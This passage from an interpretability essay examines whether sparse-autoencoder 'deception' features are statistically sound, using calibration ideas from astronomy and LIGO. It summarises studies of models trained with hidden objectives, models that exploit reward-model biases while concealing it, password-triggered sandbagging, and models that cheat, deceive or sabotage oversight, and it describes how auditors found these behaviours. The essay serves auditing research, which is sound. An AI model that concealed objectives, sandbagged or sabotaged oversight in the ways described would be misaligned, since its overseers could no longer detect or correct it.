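Even a comparison without confounds shows only that a feature and a behaviour occur together. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations, rank tests and differences between averages do not in general determine the effect of changing a feature. Ordinary texts show a model's response only to the activations they produce, and an intervention can push the model outside that range. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, Gemma 2 9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly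 speak". Removing the feature with the highest statistical score hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

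## Calibration with null data and planted signals

Hoffend ran his texts through the original Llama model to measure what his method would find in a model with nothing hidden in it. Astronomers routinely record what their instruments and software produce when no signal is present, and they add artificial signals to learn how many real ones they miss. Interpretability researchers have begun to do both, though mostly to test SAEs in general rather than particular safety features.

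### Bias, dark and flat frames

A telescope's camera adds its own signal to every picture. To remove it, astronomers take calibration frames, which are exposures without the target.

A bias frame has a closed shutter and an exposure time of zero, so it contains only the offset that the electronics add when they read out each pixel. A dark frame also has a closed shutter but lasts as long as the real exposure. It records the charge that heat releases in the detector, including "hot" pixels that can look like stars. For a flat frame, the astronomer points the telescope at something evenly lit, such as a white screen or the twilight sky. Any unevenness in the picture then comes from dust, shading in the optics or differences in sensitivity between pixels. The correction is

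corrected image = (raw image − bias − dark) / flat

The astronomer first subtracts the bias from the dark frame and both from the flat, and scales the flat to an average of 1.

SAE features need correction for both background activation and differences in sensitivity. The "climate change" feature that Ronge and colleagues found active on 97% of tokens behaves much like a hot pixel, which registers light even in the dark. A researcher can find such features by running the SAE on text without the concept, then subtract each feature's average activation on that text. Features also differ in sensitivity, so the same activation can be high for one and low for another. Texts that express a concept to a known degree, such as the graded coffee sentences in the same study, can be used to measure these differences, much as astronomers use a flat frame, an image of an evenly lit surface, to compare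 pixels.

Null data works for calibration only if it matches the test data in everything but the target. Honest text about gardening is therefore a poor calibration for deceptive text about share trading. Honest text about the same trades would be much better, because any feature for trading vocabulary would be active on it too and so is less likely to be mistaken for a deception feature.

### How the Kepler team counted false planets

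NASA's Kepler telescope measured the brightness of stars to find planets, because a star dims slightly each time a planet passes in front of it. The dips can have any period, any starting time and a range of durations, so the search involved millions of tests per star. The Kepler team set the detection threshold at 7.1 sigma so that random noise would cause about one false alarm in a four-year search of 100,000 stars. The one-sided p-value at 7.1 sigma is 6.2 × 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to one expected false alarm in about 1.6 trillion independent tests, or 16 million tests per star.

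Kepler's detection threshold was corrected for the number of trials, as is done for SAE features, but the correction was far from sufficient. The final search produced about 34,000 signals above the threshold, and most of them were not planets. Many had periods close to 372 days, the time Kepler took to orbit the Sun, which pointed to a fault in the instrument. The threshold calculation had assumed well-behaved random noise, but the real data also contained the effects of starspots, electronic interference and sudden jumps in pixel sensitivity.

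The team therefore made data in which the search could not find real planets. Turning a light curve (the record of a star's brightness) upside down changes a planet's dips into brief brightenings, which the search ignores. Many kinds of noise look much the same either way up. Cutting the light curve into long blocks and rearranging them also hides planets, because a planet's dips no longer come at regular intervals. The search still reported more than 10,000 signals in the altered data, all of them false.

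A program then vetted the signals. If it rejects a fraction *E* of the simulated false alarms, the number of false candidates it lets through in the real data is roughly

false candidates ≈ rejected signals × (1 − *E*) / *E*

To count missed planets, the team added artificial transits (the dips in starlight a planet would cause) to the data of more than 100,000 stars and checked how many the search and vetting recovered.

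The final catalogue, published in 2018, lists 4,034 candidates. For periods under 100 days, the vetting kept more than 85% of the simulated planets, and the team estimated that more than 98% of candidates were not caused by noise. The candidates most like Earth were weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around Sun-like stars. In this group, the vetting kept 76.7% of the simulated planets, but the team estimated that only 50.5% of candidates were not caused by noise, even though all of them had passed the 7.1 sigma threshold.

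The same could easily happen in a feature search. Suppose a search returns 200 candidate deception features, and follow-up tests reject 190 of them. If the same tests reject 97.5% of candidates on data without deception, then by the formula about five of the ten surviving features are false.

### Time slides and a secret signal

The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart. A real wave arrives at the two detectors no more than 10 milliseconds apart, but noise sometimes produces similar signals that close together by chance. To count these chance matches, physicists shift one detector's record by more than 10 milliseconds and search again, since any match in the shifted data must be accidental.

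For the first detection, in September 2015, the LIGO team shifted 16 days of data about 14 million times, in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of accidental matches. None was as strong as the real event. Because the team had searched for three classes of signal, it applied a trials factor of three and reported that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years.

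Shuffling the labels of honest and deceptive texts breaks the connection between features and labels but leaves each text intact, just as a time slide breaks the connection between two detectors but leaves each detector's record intact. Neither method can rule out other causes of a real correlation. The magnetic pulse from a powerful lightning strike can reach both detectors almost at once, so it produces a match in the real data but not in the shifted data. LIGO uses magnetometers, microphones and seismometers to catch such disturbances. Similarly, if deceptive texts are longer than honest ones, a researcher has to check length separately, because shuffling also breaks the connection between length and label, and a feature for long texts will look significant.

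LIGO and its European partner Virgo also tested whether their scientists would recognise a real signal. A few members could secretly add a false one by moving the detectors' mirrors. In September 2010 a strong signal, later nicknamed the Big Dog, appeared to come from the constellation Canis Major. The scientists analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was artificial. In a 2007 exercise, they noticed an artificial burst but did not consider it strong enough to claim a detection. A blind test like this measures people's judgement as well as their software, because people who know a signal is present will search harder for it.

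### Counterparts for a feature search

The table matches these methods with tests for SAE features. The parallels are loose, especially for bias frames, but each test checks for something different.

| In astronomy | In a feature search | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slides, scrambled light curves | Shuffled labels | Finds due to chance | Confounds |
| Dark frames, inverted light curves | Neutral text matched for topic | Responses to topic or style | Differences the matching overlooked |
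| Bias frames | A model with random weights | Finds that need no training of the model | Confounds that only a trained model represents |
| Bias frames | A dictionary with random directions | Finds that need no learned features | Wrong labels on learned features |
| Flat frames | Texts with a known degree of the concept | Differences in sensitivity | Responses to anything else |
| Injected transits, blind injections | A planted behaviour | Missed signals | Behaviours unlike the planted one |

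Shuffling labels takes little compute, but using a model with random weights requires training a new SAE, and planting a behaviour requires making a new model. So far, researchers have used random weights and random directions mainly to test the scores used to evaluate SAEs.

### The dead salmon and its successor

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The scanner divided the fish into 8,064 volumes, and 16 of them responded to the photographs at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, though some scans would produce more because neighbouring volumes share noise. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons removed all 16.

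In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) did something similar with BERT, an early Google language model. They set its weights to random values, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen.

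These are different kinds of error. The salmon's responses were noise, which a stricter threshold or a second scan would remove. The classifier worked on new sentences, so more data would only strengthen the result. Even a random network gives "awful" the same arbitrary vector every time, so its activations depend on which words a review contains. The association with sentiment is real, but the network did not learn it. To detect this kind of error, researchers need to test instead the null hypothesis that the trained model gives no better result than an untrained one with the same architecture.

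Méloux and colleagues propose a test of that hypothesis:

1. Apply the method to the trained model and record a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. Randomise the model's weights, apply the same method and record the statistic again.
3. Repeat this for *B* random networks.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks with a statistic of at least T) / (*B* + 1).

The formula is the same as for shuffled labels, but with random networks in place of shuffles. The researchers tried it on three tasks with 20 random networks each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the locations of places from the activations of a small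 language model, Pythia-160M. The random networks for this task kept the trained word vectors, and the trained model's final layers still did clearly better.

With 20 random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer passes at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. No layer could pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would require at least 239 random networks. The trained model's advantage on sentiment grew in the later layers, so the sentiment result doesn't show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment.

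Testing each feature in a dictionary of 65,536 at the Bonferroni limit would take about 1.3 million random networks, each with its own SAE. Comparing a feature with the best one from each random network takes far fewer, because a feature that beats the best features of 19 random networks has a global p-value of 0.05. Training 19 extra SAEs still takes much more compute than running 999 shuffles, which may explain why researchers studying safety features have not made this comparison.

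Méloux and colleagues consider their test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, and that the risk of choosing a spurious one grows with the number of candidates.

### Sensible labels for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

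- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model with random weights everywhere except in its input and output word vectors
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for every token instead of a word's vector

A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each SAE. For each feature, it then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those were the tokens on which the feature was active.

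For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also often similar for trained and random versions. The results were much the same when the researchers trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

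The paper's examples show how convincing a feature label from an untrained model can be. One feature, from a 6.9-billion-parameter model with entirely random weights, was labeled as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A researcher looking for power-seeking features might well have picked it. But in all three printed examples, the feature was active on the letters "Stark", in Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Another feature's label mentioned religion, but its printed examples were all of the word "Christian", twice in the name Hans Christian Andersen.

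These labels describe even their own features poorly, but others were accurate. For example, one feature in the untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly described that. A high score for such a feature is not a mistake, but it gives no information about what the model has learned.

### What matching scores leave open

The main objection to these studies is that a random network still receives real text, so its features can respond reliably to real words. If an SAE finds a "papers" feature in an untrained model, that feature is not false in the way that the dead salmon's apparent brain activity was. Heap and colleagues accept this. They claim only that average scores don't show whether SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one.

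Averages also barely reflect rare features. The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 features each, and Heap and colleagues scored 100 of them. If one feature in a thousand represented an abstract concept that only a trained model could have, a sample of 100 would contain no such feature about 90% of the time. Even if it contained one, the average would hardly change. Features for deception would be rarer still, so matching averages are no evidence against any particular one.

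Heap and colleagues also found a difference between the trained and random models that did not show in the averages. They measured whether each feature's activations were concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. In the random models, features that were active on more tokens generally fitted their labels less well. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels. Their features also became less tied to single tokens in later layers, which did not happen in the random models.

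Researchers can apply this objection by checking whether a feature depends on shared vocabulary. A feature that is active on "lie", "lied" and "liar" could exist in an untrained network, so its existence is not evidence that the model represents deception. A feature that is active on many kinds of deceit with no shared vocabulary would be much harder to explain this way. For example, the backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to pictures of hidden cameras, a response that word vectors alone could not produce. But a trained model can also represent topics and styles without shared words, so a feature that passes this test may still be tracking one of those instead of deception.

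### Dictionaries built on random directions

Randomizing the model's weights tests whether a feature depends on the model's training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE. Most of their tests used Google's Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The last version froze the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change only each feature's activation threshold and decoder direction.

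The researchers compare the random versions with ordinary SAEs on four measures:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels in predicting activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the random versions did, because each is the best score that any of them achieved on that measure. The SAE with fixed directions scored 0.69 on recognising concepts but only about 0.55 on editing facts. The one whose directions could move a little scored 0.73 on editing facts and 0.66 on recognising concepts. Choosing the best of several baselines is itself a small look-elsewhere effect. Across different layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons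 on these two measures. With only three training runs per SAE, the other 19 comparisons may have been too weak to show a difference.

Random directions that are allowed to move a little can also come to align with real concepts. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, including a real concept's direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very close match. Because the directions could move this far and the encoder could also learn, this SAE's good scores don't show that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

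The version with a random encoder is the most informative for a feature search, because random weights decide which texts activate each feature. About 30% of its features had a label accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The concept-recognition test picks the feature whose average activation differs most between two sets of texts, as many searches for deception features do. The best feature from the random encoder classified 64% of texts correctly, compared with 72% for a trained SAE and 50% for guessing. The random encoder therefore achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept. A researcher who reports that a deception feature classifies 72% of texts correctly should therefore also report the accuracy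 of the best random feature on the same texts.

The same study also tested whether SAEs could recover planted features. It used artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each made by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of activations per token, recovered 43%. The directions they missed were almost all rare, and all four designs still reconstructed about 71% of the variance.

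In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of planted features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. A typical planted feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest match.

Artificial data is much simpler than a language model's activations, so these percentages don't carry over directly. Korznikov and colleagues found that the design that did best in their artificial test had no such advantage on real activations, and they describe their work as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a rejection of SAEs. But the SAEs missed the rare features, and lies by an AI assistant are rare in ordinary text. If a dictionary has no feature for such lies, a search for one will still return the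 closest feature in the dictionary.

### Do the same features come back?

Researchers can also check whether a feature returns when they train another SAE from a different random start. To do so, they find the closest match in one dictionary for each direction in the other. Even two random dictionaries will agree to some extent, because the best of many matches is always better than a typical one. For *N* random directions in *d* dimensions, the best match has a cosine similarity a little below

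√(2 ln *N* / *d*)

This is the look-elsewhere effect applied to directions instead of p-values. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the chance level more exactly and used it to score SAEs. In a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when agreement between SAEs was still no better than chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise reports similarity within 1.5% of chance in SAEs that seemed to have finished training.

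Liu found agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level for a larger model, Pythia-410M. The chance level falls as the number of dimensions rises, so this ratio does not mean that Pythia's SAEs agree more closely than those for the arithmetic model. In 1,024 dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.11 for a dictionary of 4,000 features, so agreement at 4.5 times chance would be only about 0.5.

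High agreement between runs can also be an artefact. Restarting dead features during training briefly raised Liu's measure to 0.89, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises an SAE design known for stability because its runs had all started from the same directions. The runs already agreed before training, so their agreement afterwards was no evidence that they had converged on the same features.

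*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful result for the problem of random networks. The team trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, far above the chance level of roughly 0.15. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and just under 10% in at most 5%. With the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although automatic labels for them could still score highly. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which label scores would not have done.

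The features that did not reappear across runs tended to concern fragments of words, such as names beginning with "Mc", and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. They may still reflect real structure, because as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided it differently. If deception takes many related forms, SAEs may divide it differently each time too, in which case a "deception feature" from one dictionary would capture only an arbitrary part of how the model represents deception.

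*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should always report how consistent features are across training runs. For a safety feature, this would require training only a few extra SAEs and would guard against features that depend on the random initialization. It would not catch a wrong label, since the "coffee" feature that responds to coffins might appear in every run.

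### Models with planted objectives

The closest counterpart to LIGO's secret signals is an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so.

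Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could inspect its weights and training data all found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. They used a mixture of SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The game made the planted objective easier to find with an SAE than it would normally be. The researchers had trained the SAE on the invented documents, which made it unusually likely to learn features for the biases. The successful teams could also search those documents to check a suggestive feature against the text that had caused it. Outside investigators of a commercial model would normally have neither advantage. Four teams and one hidden objective are also too few to estimate reliably how often SAEs miss planted objectives. The game does show that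 an SAE feature can lead people to a real hidden objective when they can check the feature.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed one of these advantages. They built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, the one in which Hoffend later searched for concealment features, and examined it with Goodfire's public SAE, which had not been trained on the documents. Prompts that had sometimes exposed the original model almost never worked on the replica. The researchers then looked at the 20 features with the highest total activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote.

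Anyone who didn't already know the answer would have found this feature hard to recognise. In the original Llama, it is mainly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. That might explain its response to decimal places, but not to film recommendations. Because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, their test was like an injected signal whose timing the physicists already know. They say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team of auditors.

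More recent work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. AI agents with this tool found the cause of the original model's behaviour more often than agents without it. They could find it without the training data that earlier successes had relied on, so it was possible to find the objective from the activations.

Testing a method on one planted objective gives little evidence about which others it would miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. When the agent could only talk to the model, it identified the behaviour in about 37% of runs. The best tools, which used another model to generate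 many varied prompts, raised this to just over 50%.

SAEs usually helped less, but one helped the agent discover that a model opposed AI regulation, which it never did through conversation alone. The agent received a list of the features most active on 50 ordinary prompts, including some for AI governance and regulatory frameworks. These made the agent suspect the opposition, and further questions confirmed it. But such lists contain many irrelevant features, and the agents often could not tell which ones mattered. Some of the other tools made models appear misaligned when they were not, and agents wasted time on the false leads.

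The UK's AI Security Institute got similar results in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. SAEs and simple classifiers helped identify the affected models, but they were unreliable and missed some. The institute had made the models underperform unless a prompt contained a password, so real sandbagging might look quite different.

AuditBench measures missed signals much better than false positives. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and a run counts as a success if any of up to ten guesses is right. An agent that makes ten different guesses about a model with one planted behaviour is wrong at least nine times, even when the run succeeds. The Kepler team needed light curves without planets as well as ones with injected planets, because a search that reported every signal as a planet would still find all the injected ones. If AuditBench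 also included models with nothing planted, it would show how often an agent with a list of SAE features reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

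## Steering and ablation as tests of a feature

When researchers steer with a feature or ablate it, they compare a model's outputs on the same prompt with and without the intervention. Differences in topic or style between prompts therefore can't explain a change in the output, though they can explain why a feature responds differently to honest and deceptive texts. This makes interventions a good check for confounding. They protect much less against chance findings, because a researcher who steers with 1,000 features will see some striking outputs by luck. They also don't settle what a feature should be called, since a strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes.

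### Association does not determine effect

A feature can pass every statistical test and still do nothing when a researcher removes it. To prove this, Guo and colleagues treat the rest of the model as a function F that turns an activation vector **x** into an output, such as the log-probability of the right answer:

1. Record the activations and outputs on a set of prompts. The differences between the recorded activations cover some directions and leave others out.
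2. Choose a vector **z** perpendicular to all of the covered directions, and add **z** · (**x** − **x**₁) to F, where **x**₁ is one of the recorded activations.
3. The added term is zero on every recorded activation. The outputs stay the same, and so does every correlation, rank test and difference between averages.
4. Changing an activation by **Δ** now moves the output by an extra **z** · **Δ**. If part of **Δ** lies outside the covered directions, a suitable **z** makes this extra effect any number, positive or negative.

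The same data therefore fit models in which the feature has a large effect, no effect or a reversed effect. A researcher who has only recorded activations and outputs can't tell which of these matches the real model. More varied prompts would cover more directions, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, which cover at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions.

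Anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate what is missing. The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction, and a computer obtains it with one backward pass through the model, the calculation used in training. The predicted effect of a change is then

predicted effect = average over prompts of **Δ** · ∇F(**x**)

For an ablation, **Δ** is the feature's direction multiplied by the negative of its activation. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with that of a linear probe, which extrapolates from the association between the feature and the output. They used 11 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output, counting only ablations that had an effect.

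| Model | Feature and task pairs | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 97% | 35% |

The probes scored below 50% because they got some signs wrong and because a prediction of zero also counted as wrong. They read only the last token of the prompt, and in GPT-2 and the Gemma models they missed an effect in about a third of the pairs, nearly always because the feature was never active on that token. The probes also got the size of the effect wrong, typically by a factor of more than 100 when the researchers steered in small steps.

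Gradients were also better for choosing features. In 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the feature with the strongest steering effect 16 times, the statistical score three times and the probe once. But a gradient describes only small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues produced several of their best-known demonstrations at that strength or above, where a gradient would have predicted the effects poorly.

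To find deception features with gradients, a researcher has to express deception as a number, such as the log-probability of a false answer minus that of the true one. One backward pass per prompt then gives a predicted effect on that number for every feature in the dictionary. But picking the largest of 34 million predicted effects is another search with 34 million trials. Guo and colleagues chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on a separate 1,755.

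### E-values

E-values let a researcher ablate a feature on one prompt after another and stop once the result is clear. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose that removing an irrelevant feature is as likely to raise the probability of the right answer as to lower it. A gambler starts with a total of 1 and, on each prompt, bets a fraction λ of the current total that the probability will fall. The total is multiplied by 1 + λ after a fall and by 1 − λ after a rise. This running total is the e-value. If the feature is irrelevant, the total stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 no matter how many prompts are used, so the researcher can stop at any time.

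The e-BH rule is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. With *N* features and a target false discovery rate α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which

e₍ₖ₎ ≥ N / (k × α)

and reports the first *k* features. The proof is short. A reported feature has an e-value of at least N/(kα), so the share of the list that it takes up, 1/*k*, is at most α/*N* times its e-value. The e-value of an irrelevant feature averages at most 1, and there are at most *N* irrelevant features, so their expected share of the list is at most α.

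This argument holds however the features are related, so e-BH doesn't need the stricter threshold that the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction uses to allow for dependence. However, an e-value is usually weaker evidence than a p-value from the same data. If the probability falls on 24 of 30 prompts, the one-sided p-value is 0.0007. A gambler who staked 60% of their money on a fall each time would have an e-value of about 325, which guarantees only a p-value of 0.003.

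The table shows how much evidence the rule requires at a target of 5% and roughly how many prompts would provide it if the gambler chose the best stake.

| | Six finds among 89 features | One find among 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| E-value needed for each find | 297 | 680 million |
| Prompts, if ablation always lowers the probability | 9 | 30 |
| Prompts, if it does so 80% of the time | 30 | 106 |
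| Prompts, if it does so 60% of the time | 283 | 1,010 |

The large dictionary requires an e-value more than two million times higher, but less than four times as many prompts, because the e-values from successive prompts multiply. The main obstacle is computation. Ablating each of 34 million features on 30 prompts would take about a billion runs of the model, so researchers have to start from a shortlist.

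### Six features out of 89

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026 workshop poster) applied e-BH to ablations in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. Six of 89 candidate features passed at a 5% false discovery rate. Under the e-BH rule, the sixth-largest e-value must have been at least 297, and the seventh must have been below 254, the threshold for seven discoveries.

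Five of the six features already had published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. This is encouraging, although knowing which features passed may make a fit easier to see. In an artificial task where Khera knew the right answers, ten runs at a target of 5% produced no false discoveries, so the method may be stricter than necessary.

The correction covers 89 features, so it is valid only if nobody chose them by looking at their ablation effects on the same prompts. Finding six features in a search through all 24,576 in a typical GPT-2 dictionary would require e-values of about 82,000, which takes only about twice as many prompts as testing the 89.

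On the same data, Model-X knockoffs, the method that compares features with artificial copies, found nothing. This may be because their selection rule adds 1 to the estimated number of false finds before dividing by the length of the list. At a target of 5%, the list must therefore contain at least 20 features. If only six of the 89 matter, the estimated false share can't fall below 1/6, or 17%, even if all six score far above their copies and no other feature does. The minimum length was not a problem in Enkhbayar's work on sentiment, where a target of 10% required only ten features and 129 passed.

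A version of the rule without the added 1 can report a single feature but guarantees only a weaker form of control. If Khera used the standard version, knockoffs could not have reported a list of six, whatever the data, so their failure is no evidence that they are less sensitive. The artificial copies may also have been poor, since Khera, like Enkhbayar, generated them as if activations followed a normal distribution. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps to predict an outcome, not whether the model needs the feature to produce it.

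*Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) combines the two ideas by turning knockoff results into e-values, which a researcher can average over many draws of the copies. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single draw, but it doesn't remove the minimum of 20. A feature's e-value in this method is at most *N*, and e-BH requires at least *N*/(*kα*), so *k* must still be at least 1/*α*.

### What to compare a steered model with

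A useful null hypothesis for a steering experiment is that the feature has no more effect than an arbitrary change of the same size. Testing it requires control features or random directions. The unmodified model is the wrong baseline because aligned models almost never write certain things, such as plans to enslave people, so even one such answer under steering looks significant.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares each feature in its ablation test with three controls that have a similar average activation. Matching matters because removing a very active feature disturbs a model more than removing a less active one. But three controls are too few to test even one feature at the 5% level, which takes at least 19, because an irrelevant feature will have a larger effect than all three a quarter of the time.

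The same study changed its definition of ablation. At first it erased everything in the activation along the feature's direction, and later it subtracted only the feature's own contribution. The difference can be large because the directions of different features overlap. Erasing one direction also removes part of what other features contribute, and a researcher could mistake the resulting damage for the effect of the feature under test.

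Controls should include other behaviours as well as other features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. A feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but it raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%. If the study had measured only the behaviour named in each label, most of the labels would have seemed more accurate than they were.

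Testing 29 features against 11 kinds of bias gives 319 combinations. At a 5% threshold, about 16 of them would show an effect by chance, so side effects need correction for multiple comparisons just as features do. Anthropic also found that the model did worse on general knowledge when the steering factor went beyond 5 in either direction. The original demonstration in which Claude wrote a scam email used ten times the feature's maximum, which seems to be well outside that range.

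### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most thorough search by steering when they studied their malicious versions of GPT-4o. They ranked 2.1 million features and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 at a fixed strength. They then tried the 40 most effective features at 15 strengths each and kept ten of those features. This made 1,600 steering settings, not counting the tests in which they suppressed features in the malicious models.

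The researchers ranked, selected and scored the features on the same 44 prompts, which can exaggerate the features' effects. Suppose that steering with an arbitrary feature makes 2% of answers malicious, and that each prompt gets one answer. About two of 1,000 features would produce at least five malicious answers out of 44 by luck, an apparent rate of at least 11%. To see how much of the measured effect comes from selection, the researchers could steer with another 1,000 features, drawn at random from the dictionary, and select the best ten in the same way.

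Other results make chance an unlikely explanation for the main finding. Suppressing each of the ten features made the malicious models less malicious. When the researchers repeated the ranking with activations on the training data instead of the 44 prompts, four of the ten features were still in the top 100. An arbitrary feature has about a one in 21,000 chance of ranking that high. Two others were no longer in the top 1,000, so the evidence is not equally good for all ten.

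The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also separated prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unscrupulous character from ordinary requests. A random role-play prompt scored higher than a random ordinary request 96% of the time. The researchers had not used these prompts to select the feature.

It is less clear what the features represent. Four of the ten concern sarcasm, and others have labels such as "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". When the researchers steered with the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o wrote like a comically evil character. The grading instructions counted an evil answer as misaligned even if the model seemed to be joking. The experiment shows that the feature makes GPT-4o write like a villain, as Wang and colleagues also conclude, but it does not show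 that the feature represents a goal. Steering with the feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make its factual answers less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature made them less accurate.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a feature closer to deception. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, which also made it more deceptive. They then steered with the 100 features that had become most active. A feature for conversations in which one character lies to another was the second most effective at raising the score on a test of deception about tools. A feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at raising the score on a test of sabotaging oversight.

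This is the right kind of evidence for a deception feature, but the ranking alone is weak. If five of the 100 features had labels that would have seemed to fit, at least one would be in the top two by chance about 10% of the time. The researchers also ran two more tests, which gave them more chances of a fitting result. Strengthening the deception feature raised the scores on all three tests, including one for inventing impossible facts, so its effect was not specific to deception.

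### Suppressing awareness of being tested

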